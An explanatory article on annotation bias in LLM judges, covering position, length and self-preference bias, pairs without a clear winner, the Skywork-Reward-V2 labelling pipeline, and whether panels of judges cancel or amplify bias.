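# Annotation bias in LLM judges: several valid answers, missing context and missing knowledge

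## What an LLM judge does and what counts as bias

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns to produce text from a large amount of existing text. An LLM judge is an LLM that grades responses, usually from other models, by scoring each one or choosing the better of two.

Developers use LLM judges because they need more grades than people can supply. Some tasks, such as writing a travel post about Hawaii, have no answer key. Older automatic metrics compare a response with a reference answer and often miss fluency, coherence and creativity (Li, Dong and colleagues, *LLMs-as-Judges*, 2024). People can judge these qualities, but slowly. Feng, Wang and colleagues (*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025) timed 20 graduate-level researchers and found that comparing two answers took 7.3 minutes on average in an easy set and 10.4 in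 a hard one. At the easy rate, 100,000 comparisons would take about 12,000 hours. *JudgeLM* (2023) puts the cost of 100,000 judgments from OpenAI's GPT-4 at about $4,000, at that year's prices. A developer can also use the same judge again when a new model is ready, while it is hard to bring back the same group of people.

### One judgment, step by step

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the full wording of a procedure that much of the later work follows. The judge receives a single prompt containing instructions, the user's question, response A and response B. The instructions require it to choose the assistant that better follows the user's request, weighing helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the assistants' names. The judge writes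 a short explanation and ends with a code for A, B or a tie, which a program reads.

In one example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks about business etiquette in Japan, and both responses are tidy lists that cover business cards, punctuality and gifts. GPT-4, as judge, preferred response A, which it rated as more detailed and better organised. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the two responses and asked again, GPT-4 preferred the other one, with a different but also plausible explanation, that it covered a wider range of topics.

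Their remedy is to ask the judge twice, once with the responses in each order, and to count a win only when the same response wins both times. Any other result is a tie. Han and Kim (2026) apply the same rule to current models in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*.

### Where the labels go

A single verdict is of little use, so developers collect thousands. The simplest summary is a win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins, counting a tie as half a win. For more than two systems, Han and Kim fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength *s* such that system *i* beats system *j* with probability *s*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). Sorting the systems by strength gives a leaderboard. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes how researchers often check such leaderboards against the rankings of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous systems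 and vote for the better response.

Developers also use the labels for training. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled as preferred. Developers use many of these pairs to train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. Unlike a pairwise judge, a reward model scores each response independently (*JudgeBench*, 2024), and the response with the higher score is then preferred. During reinforcement learning, the chat model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. When the labels or scores come from a language model rather than from people, this is called training by AI feedback. Feng and colleagues also describe using a judge after training to select the best of several draft answers before the user sees one. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes filtering synthetic training data among the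 uses of judges.

Bias matters more when the judge's labels are used for training. A flawed leaderboard misleads its readers, but bias in training labels can pass into the reward model and then into how a chat assistant writes.

### Agreement, gold labels and forced choice

Researchers test a judge against gold labels, which they treat as correct. These labels usually come from human graders or from how the test was built, for instance when one of two maths answers is known to be wrong. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge's choice matches the gold label. Guessing gives about 50% agreement when every pair must have a winner and about 33% when ties count as a third option.

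Measured agreement depends on how ties are treated. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human experts on the opening questions of MT-bench, their set of 80 two-part questions. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of pairs, and the experts agreed with one another on 81%. With ties included, those figures fall to 66% and 63%. Feng and colleagues cite the 63% as evidence that human labels are an unreliable standard, but the same graders agreed on 81% of pairs when ties were excluded.

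Some researchers correct agreement for chance with Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) did this for 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. Their best judge on MT-bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 0.85 but a kappa of 0.51. Chance probably explains only part of the difference, because 85% agreement on two equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.70, and the raw figure excludes pairs that human graders called ties.

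A gold label also assumes that one label is correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when several labels are reasonable but graders must pick one, a format called forced choice. Suppose a grader is asked whether a comment is toxic and finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable. The grader picks one, and the record doesn't show that the other seemed reasonable too. Another grader with the same view may pick the other answer. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting graders select every option they find reasonable. In their test, which used five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the judge chosen by the usual validation performed 34% worse than the one chosen by their method.

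Forced choice between two responses has the same defect because it turns a near-tie into a win. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare each of 29 pairs of good responses 50 times, and also score every response separately. The scores differed on average by only 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both judges kept picking winners. The sample is small, and Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched responses, so the problem may be less severe for everyday pairs.

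### Random error and bias

An LLM judge can make random or systematic errors, and the two need different treatment. Random errors shift some verdicts towards A and others towards B, so they largely cancel over many pairs. Systematic errors shift verdicts in one direction, so collecting more verdicts only makes the wrong result look more certain. Annotation bias is a systematic error in which a judge favours some responses for reasons other than their quality.

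In Yagubyan's repeated trials, on average 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its own majority verdict on the same pair. Some of this apparent instability may be bias, since the order of the responses also varied from trial to trial.

A judge can be repeatable and still biased. For example, a judge that always answered "A" would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues found judges whose verdicts were almost perfectly stable from run to run but still favoured one position. The most biased was Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, which favoured one position about 69% of the time. Every pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position 50% of the time.

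Han and Kim show why the distinction matters for sample size. They had five judges re-grade 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons and measured how many verdicts it took to identify the model that human voters preferred. Two of the judges needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 model pairs, whereas human votes needed 50 or more on eight of those pairs. So a judge can be less noisy than a voter. Another judge failed to identify the human preference on 16 of the 23 pairs at any size tested, up to 100 verdicts. Its win rates on those pairs were on the wrong side of 50% or too close to it, so collecting more of its verdicts would help little.

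Three biases recur in the literature.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt, as in the example about Japan. Showing the judge the responses in both orders exposes it.

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for the longer response even when it is no clearer or more accurate. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by padding 23 answers with a reworded copy of their own lists. GPT-3.5 and the first Claude model judged the padded answer better in 91% of cases. Newer judges seem to do better, but how much better depends on the measure. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, but they used only one set of instructions and a simple correlation that did not control for answer quality. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the bias varies by model family, so a correction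 that works for one provider's judge may fail for another's.

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour text that it wrote itself or, more loosely, text from models of the same provider. One explanation, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) takes from earlier work, is that judges may favour familiar text, which is easy for them to predict, and their own text is the easiest. Han and Kim compared five judges with human voters and found that three favoured their own provider's systems, one disfavoured them and one did neither.

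Swapping the order of the answers does not correct these last two biases. A judge that favors long answers will choose the longer one in either position, so its two verdicts will be consistent despite the bias.

### Pairs without a winner that the judge can find

The biases above can affect a judge's choice most when quality alone does not determine which response is better. Skywork-Reward-V2, a 2025 paper on a family of reward models of the same name, traced strong bias in LLM judges to three such situations.

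Some prompts have several valid answers. For example, a judge might compare two responses to "Suggest a name for my grey kitten," one offering Pebble and the other Smoke. Both answer the request, and neither the prompt nor the usual grading instructions provide a basis for ranking them.

Other prompts leave out context that the answer depends on. A user asks, "Should I leave a tip at the restaurant tonight?" One response recommends 20% and the other advises against tipping. The first suits a diner in New York and the second suits one in Tokyo, but the prompt does not name the city. A prompt that omits such facts about the user or the purpose is called an underspecified query.

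Sometimes the judge lacks the knowledge to tell which response is correct. Suppose a user asks, "When does the last train from Leeds to York leave tonight?" One response gives 23:12 and the other 23:40. The timetable has the answer, but a judge without it can only go by how the two responses sound.

The kitten and tip comparisons are ill-posed because the prompt and the stated criteria do not determine a single better response. This is true for every judge, human or machine, however much it knows about kittens or restaurants. The train comparison does have a better response, but some judges lack the knowledge to identify it, while a judge that can open the timetable can do so easily. Missing knowledge therefore depends on both the question and the judge.

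The three situations therefore need different fixes. Naming the city gives the tipping question a definite answer. The train question already has one, which the judge can find if given the timetable. More context or knowledge won't settle the choice between Pebble and Smoke unless it includes a criterion, such as a preference for short names.

A judge may also fail to use knowledge it has. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a math problem about a bookshop, where the correct total is $280, along with two wrong responses, $115 and $295. As judge, GPT-4 said $295 was correct and gave arithmetic to match. When they asked it the same question without the responses, it answered $280.

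### How agreement can hide a bias

To see why these pairs matter, suppose there are 100 preference pairs, each with one response from a long-winded model and one from a terse model. The long-winded model's response is clearly better in 30 pairs, and the terse model's is clearly better in another 30. The judge is right on 90% of these 60, and its errors are split evenly between the two models. In the other 40 pairs, neither response is better, but the human graders had to choose one, so their gold labels are effectively coin flips.

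On the 60 clear pairs, the judge matches 54 gold labels. On the other 40, it matches 20 on average, because any choice has an even chance of matching a coin flip. Expected agreement is therefore 74%.

Now let the judge lean. Whenever there is no better response, it picks the long-winded model 80% of the time.

| Pairs | Expected matches with gold labels | Wins for the long-winded model, judge without a lean | Wins for the long-winded model, judge with the lean |
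|---|---|---|---|
| 60 with a clear winner | 54 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 without one | 20 | 20 | 32 |
| All 100 | 74 | 50 | 62 |

Agreement stays at 74%, but the long-winded model's win rate rises from 50% to 62%, so a reader of the leaderboard would conclude that it is the better model. Cohen's kappa does not detect the lean, because it is 0.48 with or without it. More data would not help either. With 100 pairs, chance on the 40 undecided ones typically moves the win rate by about three points in either direction. With 10,000 pairs in the same proportions, that shrinks to about 0.3 points, but the lean still adds 12.

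Comparing win rates does reveal the lean. Guerdan and colleagues define a judge's estimation bias as the rate it reports minus the rate human graders report, which in this example is 62 − 50 = 12 points. Han and Kim cite work by Dorner and colleagues (2025) showing that bias can distort rankings even when a judge's accuracy is high.

The example assumes that the human graders have no lean of their own. If they also picked the long-winded model in 80% of the 40 undecided pairs, independently of the judge, they would agree with the judge on 68% of those pairs instead of 50%. Overall agreement would rise from 74% to about 81%, and the win rates would match at 62%. The judge would look better by both measures even though its lean had not changed.

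## Skywork-Reward-V2: labelling millions of preference pairs

By 2025, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, shared a base model or had very similar training data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI tried to improve the data instead of the training method. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, where language models had written many of the labels. After checking and relabelling, they kept 26 million pairs and trained eight reward models on them. The strongest outscored every earlier open reward model on seven benchmarks.

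No team can check 40 million preference pairs by hand, so Liu and colleagues used LLM judges for much of the work. Their remarks about bias come from that experience.

### The claim and its basis

In Appendix E.4, a list of lessons from the annotation work, Liu and colleagues report that when they inspected early annotations, "different LLMs exhibit strong annotation bias". The same lesson is mostly favourable to LLM judges. For maths and coding questions, they found LLMs more efficient and reliable than human annotators, who may not be experts in every kind of problem.

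Skywork-Reward-V2 attributes annotation bias to various sources, including prompts with several correct answers or none, which it calls highly context-dependent, and prompts that require external knowledge. It suggests that agents could mitigate the problem because they can search the web or do deeper research.

Skywork-Reward-V2 describes prompts with several answers or none as context-dependent. Missing context is still worth treating as a separate source of bias, because more context would settle the tipping question but not the kitten one.

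The claim is based on inspecting annotations, but the passage doesn't give the number inspected. It also gives no definition of bias, no bias figure for any model and no estimate of how much each source contributed. Nor is it clear whether the models were biased in the same direction. If they were biased in different directions, combining their verdicts could cancel out some of the bias, but any bias they shared would remain.

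The early judges included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and open models such as Llama 3.3 70B. Liu and colleagues added judges with web search only in the final stage, so their belief about agents was probably a prediction about a tool the biased judges didn't have. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*. In the abstracts of both versions, Liu and colleagues credit the results to data quality and human guidance and don't mention annotation bias.

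### How a pair gets its label

In Stage 1 of Skywork-Reward-V2, people and LLMs together label just under a million pairs over eight rounds. In Stage 2, LLMs and reward models process the remaining tens of millions without human annotators.

**Preference attributes.** Before anyone judges a pair, an LLM describes it under five headings: the type of task, whether the preference is objective, how controversial it is, what qualities a user would want, and a guideline for judging that pair. For the question about the last train from Leeds to York, the guideline might be to prefer the response that matches the timetable. Human checkers reviewed the attributes of 500 pairs, accepted 96.2% of the task types and 87.4% of the objectivity labels, and gave the guidelines an average score of 4.03 out of five. About three-quarters of the Stage 1 pairs counted as objective.

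A team of fewer than 20 trained human annotators, including some of the paper's authors, then labels part of the data. They see the conversation, the two responses and the attributes, which they can correct. If the choice between the responses depends on a fact, they must use a search engine. If it depends on whether code works, they have an LLM run the code. They may also consult leading LLMs, but they must not leave the decision to a model.

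Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes to label and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. At the reported 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, nine months of work would yield roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels. Liu and colleagues call these labels gold and those from LLM judges silver.

**Error-driven selection.** In each round, the team trains a reward model on the silver labels and tests it on the gold ones. For each gold pair, the reward model's scores give a probability *p* that the response people preferred is the better one:

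*p* = σ(score of the preferred response − score of the rejected response)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, *p* is 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the reward model scores the wrong response higher.

The team then looks for *k* similar pairs among those that nobody has yet verified, using this rule:

- If *p* ≤ 0.5, *k* = 8.
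- If *p* > 0.5, *k* = 8(1 − *p*), rounded up.

If the reward model gives the right response a probability of 0.8, the team retrieves two similar pairs, because 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, which rounds up to 2. At *p* = 0.4 it would retrieve eight, and at *p* = 0.99 only one. The rule therefore directs most of the new labelling towards questions that the reward model gets wrong or judges with low confidence.

A program finds similar pairs by converting each conversation and its attributes into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar texts. The embedding leaves out the two responses, so two pairs can count as similar because their conversations contain the same kind of question, even if their responses contain quite different claims.

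A second retrieval step finds gold pairs similar to each newly selected pair. The LLM judge's prompt includes up to eight of them, with their human labels and attributes, before the pair to be labelled. The judge also receives the human annotators' guidelines, without the passages about consulting LLMs. Models that cannot browse the web receive a version without the web search instructions.

Each model judges the pair several times, and the team takes its most frequent verdict, a method called self-consistency. The team then merges the results across models to limit the bias of any single one. The two responses appear in random order as "Candidate 1" and "Candidate 2".

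Random order and repeated judgments would not correct a preference for long responses. Merging the models' judgments would not correct it either if the models shared it. The human examples can correct a shared preference if the human annotators do not have it too.

Stage 2 curates the data automatically. The best reward model from Stage 1 checks the public datasets' original labels. If it gives the labelled winner a probability above 0.5, the team keeps the pair without relabelling it. Otherwise, LLM judges decide the label, again with human-labelled examples in the prompt. A further reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provides another check.

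Liu and colleagues also tried reversing the labels of pairs that the process had rejected. Many of these public labels apparently had the wrong winner. People who checked a sample agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of the reversals. With two older Skywork reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%. An experimental reward model averaged 88.6 on the seven benchmarks when it also learned from reversed pairs and 85.8 when it didn't.

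### Retrieved examples and retrieved evidence

The method Liu and colleagues call "adaptive retrieval" retrieves other preference pairs as examples. It differs from evidence retrieval, which finds outside documents or facts that the judge can check the responses against.

For the Leeds train, example retrieval might find a pair about the last bus from Bristol to Bath, in which annotators preferred the response with the correct time. The judge can learn from this pair that accuracy matters more than a friendly tone, but it would still need the timetable, which evidence retrieval would provide, to determine whether the train leaves at 23:12 or 23:40.

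Examples are more useful when the judge lacks a standard. If annotators had repeatedly preferred responses that asked the user for a missing location, the judge could apply that rule to the tipping question. If they had preferred short names for pets, it could choose Smoke over Pebble. Its labels would then be more consistent with theirs, although the kitten's owner might not care about short names.

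### Agreement with the human labels

Liu and colleagues tested the approach by relabelling their gold pairs in four ways and comparing the results with the original human labels. They separated objective pairs from subjective ones, on which people might reasonably disagree.

| Labelling method | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone | 75% | 63% |
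| LLMs with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| LLMs with human curation and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |
| Humans without LLM tools | 81% | 76% |

LLMs working alone did much worse on subjective pairs, with 63% agreement against 75% on objective pairs. If the two labels are equally common, these figures correspond to Cohen's kappas of 0.26 and 0.50. People without LLM tools also did worse on subjective pairs, but their agreement fell by five percentage points rather than twelve. This fits the claim that LLM judges have particular trouble when there is no single correct answer.

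The 63% figure does not show that the judges are biased, because a judge that guessed at random on many subjective pairs could also score 63%. To show bias, Liu and colleagues would have to report the direction of the errors, for instance how often each judge and people chose the longer response on the same pairs. The table does not include this breakdown or separate the results by model.

The gain from human curation is also hard to interpret, because the paper does not specify how much people contributed to the second and third methods. Liu and colleagues attribute the second method's advantage over unaided people to LLMs' ability to verify facts with tools, which suggests that people and models worked together. Much of the rise from 75% to 87% may therefore come from human decisions.

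Adding retrieved examples raised agreement by another six points on objective pairs and seven on subjective ones. The examples usually contain no facts about the question at hand, so the gain on objective pairs is surprising if missing facts caused most of the errors there. Perhaps the judges often had the relevant facts but gave them different weight than the annotators did.

Some examples may also have revealed the answer to the judge. The team removed duplicates only when the conversation and both responses matched, so two gold pairs could share a prompt and one response. An example could then show the judge which solution the annotators had accepted for the same maths problem. If so, the gain would be smaller on questions unlike any in the gold set.

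### What the gold labels measure

The table treats the original human labels as correct, but those labels and the judges' verdicts drew on some of the same sources. Annotators and judges followed the same guidelines, which LLMs had drafted for each pair, although people checked and edited those in the gold set. The annotators could also consult GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, which were all among the judges.

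The connection was even closer for objective pairs. To save time, the team had LLMs mark individual responses as correct or incorrect in batches before annotators saw them. The annotators still made the final decision, and they generally read the responses. But if an annotator accepted a mistaken mark, the mistake became a gold label, and a judge that later made the same mistake would be counted as agreeing with the gold label.

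Agreement with these labels therefore partly measures how closely a judge follows the protocol. This is less worrying for objective pairs, where annotators had to check facts with a search engine and could correct an LLM, because a judge that agrees with a well-checked label will usually be right.

Subjective pairs can't be checked this way. On these pairs, LLMs with human curation and retrieved examples matched 84% of the gold labels, while people without LLM tools matched 76%. The examples and guidelines probably showed the LLMs how this small group of annotators made its decisions, rather than giving them a better understanding of human taste than people have. If the group tended to favour long answers, the LLMs could learn to do the same, and agreement would rise.

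Liu and colleagues recognise part of this problem. Their annotators follow set attributes and guidelines instead of stating their own preferences, which makes the labels more consistent but may leave out minority preferences. That consistency is useful to a developer who wants millions of labels under one policy, but it is weak evidence that the judges have become less biased.

### What the labels did for the reward models

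Liu and colleagues scored the reward models on benchmarks that other researchers had built, so these scores are a more independent test of the labelling method. A reward model trained on better labels should score higher.

In an early version of the project with 16 million pairs, training on 12 million additional unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model. However, about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outscore the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

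In the first round of Stage 1, curation by LLM judges alone added 0.1 points to the reward model's average score, which Liu and colleagues say may be noise. They report a gain of 2.3 points from human curation and 0.9 from adding human-labelled examples to the judges' prompts. The paper's text and figure describe the baselines for these two gains differently, so the exact gains are uncertain, but human curation clearly contributed the most.

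A separate experiment tested what made the human labels useful. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs, with more help each time, and the team trained a reward model on each set.

| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, plus preference attributes | 72.1 |
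| The full protocol, including search and LLM tools | 74.2 |

The first gain, 0.4 points, is too small to rely on, because reward models trained on the three sets already differed by as much as 0.6 points before the experiment. The attributes added 0.7 points, barely more than that earlier difference. The full protocol added another 2.1, a much clearer improvement.

Labels from people who saw only the pair were therefore little more valuable than labels from the LLM judges. This supports the idea that missing criteria and knowledge make comparison difficult, and suggests that they affect human annotators too. But the full protocol combined web search, LLM assistants, code execution and detailed rules for each type of task, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

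The difference between human-guided and fully automatic curation grew over more rounds. After eight rounds, a reward model trained on the original labels scored 72.2. Filtering by LLMs and a reward model, without human-labelled examples, raised the score to 74.2, while the human-guided process raised it to 79.0. When the team also reversed rejected labels, automatic curation scored 74.5 and human-guided curation 83.0.

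These results come from judges released in 2024 and 2025. Liu and colleagues could not afford to run the newest reasoning models on the whole dataset, and they leave open whether stronger models would still need human guidance.

A small amount of human labelling can achieve a lot if it is directed at the right pairs. *RLTHF* describes a system that uses a reward model to find pairs that LLMs have probably mislabelled and sends those to people. On two datasets, it matched the results of full human annotation with 6–7% of the human effort. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues trained a router to assign each pair to a person or a language model, and they report better labels as a result. Liu and colleagues instead use human labels as examples for the judges and to test the reward model, but they also concentrate new work on the pairs that cause errors.

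### Whether search reduced the bias

In the final stage, the team added judges that could look things up: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4, each with search, and an agent called Deep Research. This made it possible to test the belief stated in Appendix E.4, most simply by having the same model label the same pairs with and without search.

The paper reports no such test. The agreement table does not separate judges with search from the others. The experiment on annotation tools gave people search along with several other aids. The run without human guidance removed the human-labelled examples, so it measures the value of those examples, not of search. Other researchers have since run controlled tests of web search.

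The closest test in the appendices combines all the annotating LLMs into a single judge. On JudgeBench, which uses difficult questions with checkable answers, the combined judge scored 87.8 and the best Skywork reward model 83.4. The judge also scored higher on the correctness half of PPE, another benchmark (89.6 to 87.2), but lower on the half that uses human votes from Chatbot Arena (75.7 to 79.8).

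The combined judge's advantage was thus on questions with answers that can be found, as one would expect if search helped. But it also used stronger models than the early judges, took several verdicts from each model and merged them. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 86.2 on JudgeBench by itself at its highest effort setting, so reasoning alone could account for most of the combined judge's result.

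The o3-mini scores suggest that some judges need more than longer reasoning. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on JudgeBench's reasoning questions from 69.4 to 89.8, but its score on knowledge questions rose only from 63.0 to 67.5. If a judge doesn't know a fact, thinking for longer often won't produce it. Search can supply the fact, though the best Skywork reward model scored 79.9 on the same knowledge questions without searching.

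In any case, search would address only part of the claim. An agent could look up the railway timetable on the web, but not which city the diner is in or which kitten name is better.

### Pairs that the annotators could not decide

Liu and colleagues found many pairs with almost no usable difference between the responses. In some, the user had asked a vague question and both responses asked for clarification in slightly different words. Even trained annotators with detailed guidelines could not always tell which response was better.

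The team prioritized objective pairs with low controversy. If an annotator could not determine a preference, the team discarded the pair without asking the LLM judges about it, which was a sensible way to keep arbitrary labels out of the training data.

It also removed the pairs that would have tested the claim most directly. The 63% agreement of LLMs on subjective pairs comes only from pairs that a human annotator could decide, so it doesn't measure how judges behave when neither response is better.

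Discarding such pairs does not teach the reward model to give equally good responses the same score either, because each remaining pair trains it only to score one response above the other. If it later scores Pebble and Smoke, the two scores will almost certainly differ, and reinforcement learning will favour the higher-scoring one even though the difference is meaningless.

An annotator can give up on a pair, but stage 2 has no equivalent option. The first filter keeps a label even if the reward model gives the labelled winner a probability of only 0.51, which means the two responses scored almost equally. Stage 2 supplied most of the 26 million pairs, so the final dataset may still contain many near-ties labelled as clear preferences.

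Early experiments by Liu and colleagues point to an alternative. Reward models tended to learn superficial cues, such as plain-text formatting, when the researchers mixed pairs that reflected opposite preferences. They also found that LLM judges produced better labels when they wrote out the intended preference for each pair in advance. They describe these findings as under-studied and give no figures, but we would expect the improvement in labels if some of the judges' errors came from missing criteria.

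A stated criterion can settle which response in a pair is better, but not everyone will share that criterion. People differ over tone, level of detail and how to balance helpfulness against harmlessness, even when a question has a correct answer. Liu and colleagues therefore doubt that a single reward model can represent the full range of human preferences, and suggest models that adapt to the person or the context.

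## Panels of judges: do different models make the same errors?

A panel is a group of LLM judges that vote on the same pair, as in Skywork's pipeline, which merges their verdicts. How much a panel helps depends on whether its members make the same errors.

Suppose three judges each choose the better response 70% of the time and err independently, so that one judge's mistake on a pair makes a mistake by the others no more likely. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

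0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time, and nine such judges would reach 90%. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If the three judges make identical errors, the panel's accuracy stays at 70%.

The same calculation applies to bias. Suppose three judges vote independently on two equally good responses, one longer than the other. If each judge picks the longer response 70% of the time, the majority picks it 78.4% of the time, so voting increases the bias. If instead one judge picks the longer response 70% of the time, another picks the shorter one 70% of the time and the third has no preference, the biases cancel and the majority picks each response half the time.

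### Testing judges with altered responses

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six judges for 12 biases with an automated method called CALM. A judge compares two responses, then compares them again after the program changes something that should not matter. For length bias, a language model pads one of the responses. For authority bias, it adds a citation to an invented book. For bandwagon bias, the program leaves the responses unchanged but adds a statement that most people prefer one of them.

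The robustness rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same after the change. The judges' output is partly random, so some verdicts would change anyway. Ye and colleagues therefore also measured how often a judge repeated its verdict when nothing had changed.

| Judge | Same verdict after swapping the order | After adding a fake citation | After a claim about majority opinion | With nothing changed |
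|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.6% | 66.2% | 68.8% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 81.8% | 84.6% | 63.8% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 78.7% | 79.1% | 92.5% |
| GLM-4 | 78.1% | 79.6% | 69.0% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 83.2% | 86.5% | 61.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 76.0% | 77.9% | 71.0% | 90.4% |

The last column gives a baseline for the others, the share of verdicts each model changed when its input stayed the same. GPT-4-Turbo changed 18% of its verdicts when the order changed and 14% when nothing did, so order probably had little effect on it. For ChatGPT, the figures were 43% and 9%.

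The judges also had different weaknesses. Claude 3.5 was the least affected by answer order and fake citations, but the most affected by majority opinion. This is encouraging for panels, since a cue that misleads one judge may not mislead another.

A robustness rate doesn't give the direction of a change, though. Two judges with the same rate on padded responses could be shifting towards the longer response or away from it, and the difference matters for a panel. Ye and colleagues report that as they padded responses further, some judges turned against the longer version while others came to favour it.

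They also conclude that bias is stronger on everyday preference data than on factual questions, where the gap in quality between responses is usually larger. That fits the idea that biases matter most when neither response is clearly better. But they tested different biases on the two kinds of data, and adding emotional language still changed roughly 20% to 35% of verdicts on the factual questions.

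### Which way the judges lean

*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models as judges. Their average agreement with human labels was 63.0% when the response that people preferred came first and 69.3% when it came second, so the judges leaned towards the second response. According to He and colleagues, earlier work had instead reported judges sticking to the same position. They suggest that models struggle with long prompts, and the second response is closer to the final instruction.

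The results behind the average differ widely. On summaries of Reddit posts, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters chose the second summary about 83% of the time, regardless of which one people preferred, while Qwen2 7B chose the first about 55% of the time. The overall average probably understates the lean toward one position, because in a third task the models had to choose the more harmful response, which reverses the lean's effect on the agreement figures.

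The direction of position bias differs in other tests. Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, reports that eight models chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. With one style of label, an instruction to avoid position bias raised the preference for the second option by more than five percentage points. But Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that all nine judges leaned towards response A on RewardBench, despite a similar instruction.

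*Judging the Judges* found almost no position bias when five judges compared identical responses. They could declare a tie, which is an easy verdict when the responses are the same.

The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on the models and the wording of the prompt. But within each of Padolsey's and Kohli's experiments, the judges mostly leaned the same way, so a vote would not cancel the bias. Showing each judge both orders is a better remedy.

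**Length and formatting.** *Judging the Judges* measured length and formatting bias with pairs of responses that a fair judge should call a tie. In the length test, one response was usually a padded version of the other. In the formatting test, the same content appeared once as plain prose and once in markdown with headings, bullet points and bold type. Each score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other, so zero means no overall preference.

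| Judge | Lean towards the longer response | Lean towards markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

A mixed panel could reduce the length bias of the first three judges but would not reverse it, because no judge has a strong bias in the opposite direction. Claude's −0.12 is a difference of six verdicts across 50 pairs, which could easily be chance.

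Voting works less well for formatting, because all five judges lean towards markdown. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two annotators are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is wide.

**Self-preference.** Panels should help more here, because judges that favour their own text don't all favour the same text. Ye and colleagues compared the score out of ten that each judge gave its own responses with the score other judges gave them. Qwen2 gave itself 7.64 and the others gave it 6.58. For Claude 3.5 the scores were 7.04 and 6.55, and for ChatGPT they were 5.21 and 5.72. The study's summary measure ignores whether the difference is positive or negative, so ChatGPT appears more biased towards itself than Claude does, although it scored itself lower than the other judges did.

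A panel drawn from several providers spreads these preferences across those providers' systems. It can still be unfair to a system whose provider has no judge on the panel, because its rivals have a judge that favors them. Excluding each judge from comparisons that involve its own provider's systems would avoid this.

### Correcting each judge separately

A developer can also try to reduce each judge's bias before combining votes. *Judging the Judges* compared nine strategies. The most successful one has the judge score five criteria, reason step by step and, following Zheng and colleagues, compare the answers in both orders.

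| Judge | Agreement with people on MT-bench, simple prompt | Agreement with the combined strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% |

The gains for Claude and Gemini Flash remain significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but the gain for Llama does not. Some of Flash's improvement probably comes from calling more ties. Its share of ties rose from 4% to 16%, closer to the 24% of these pairs that people had called ties.

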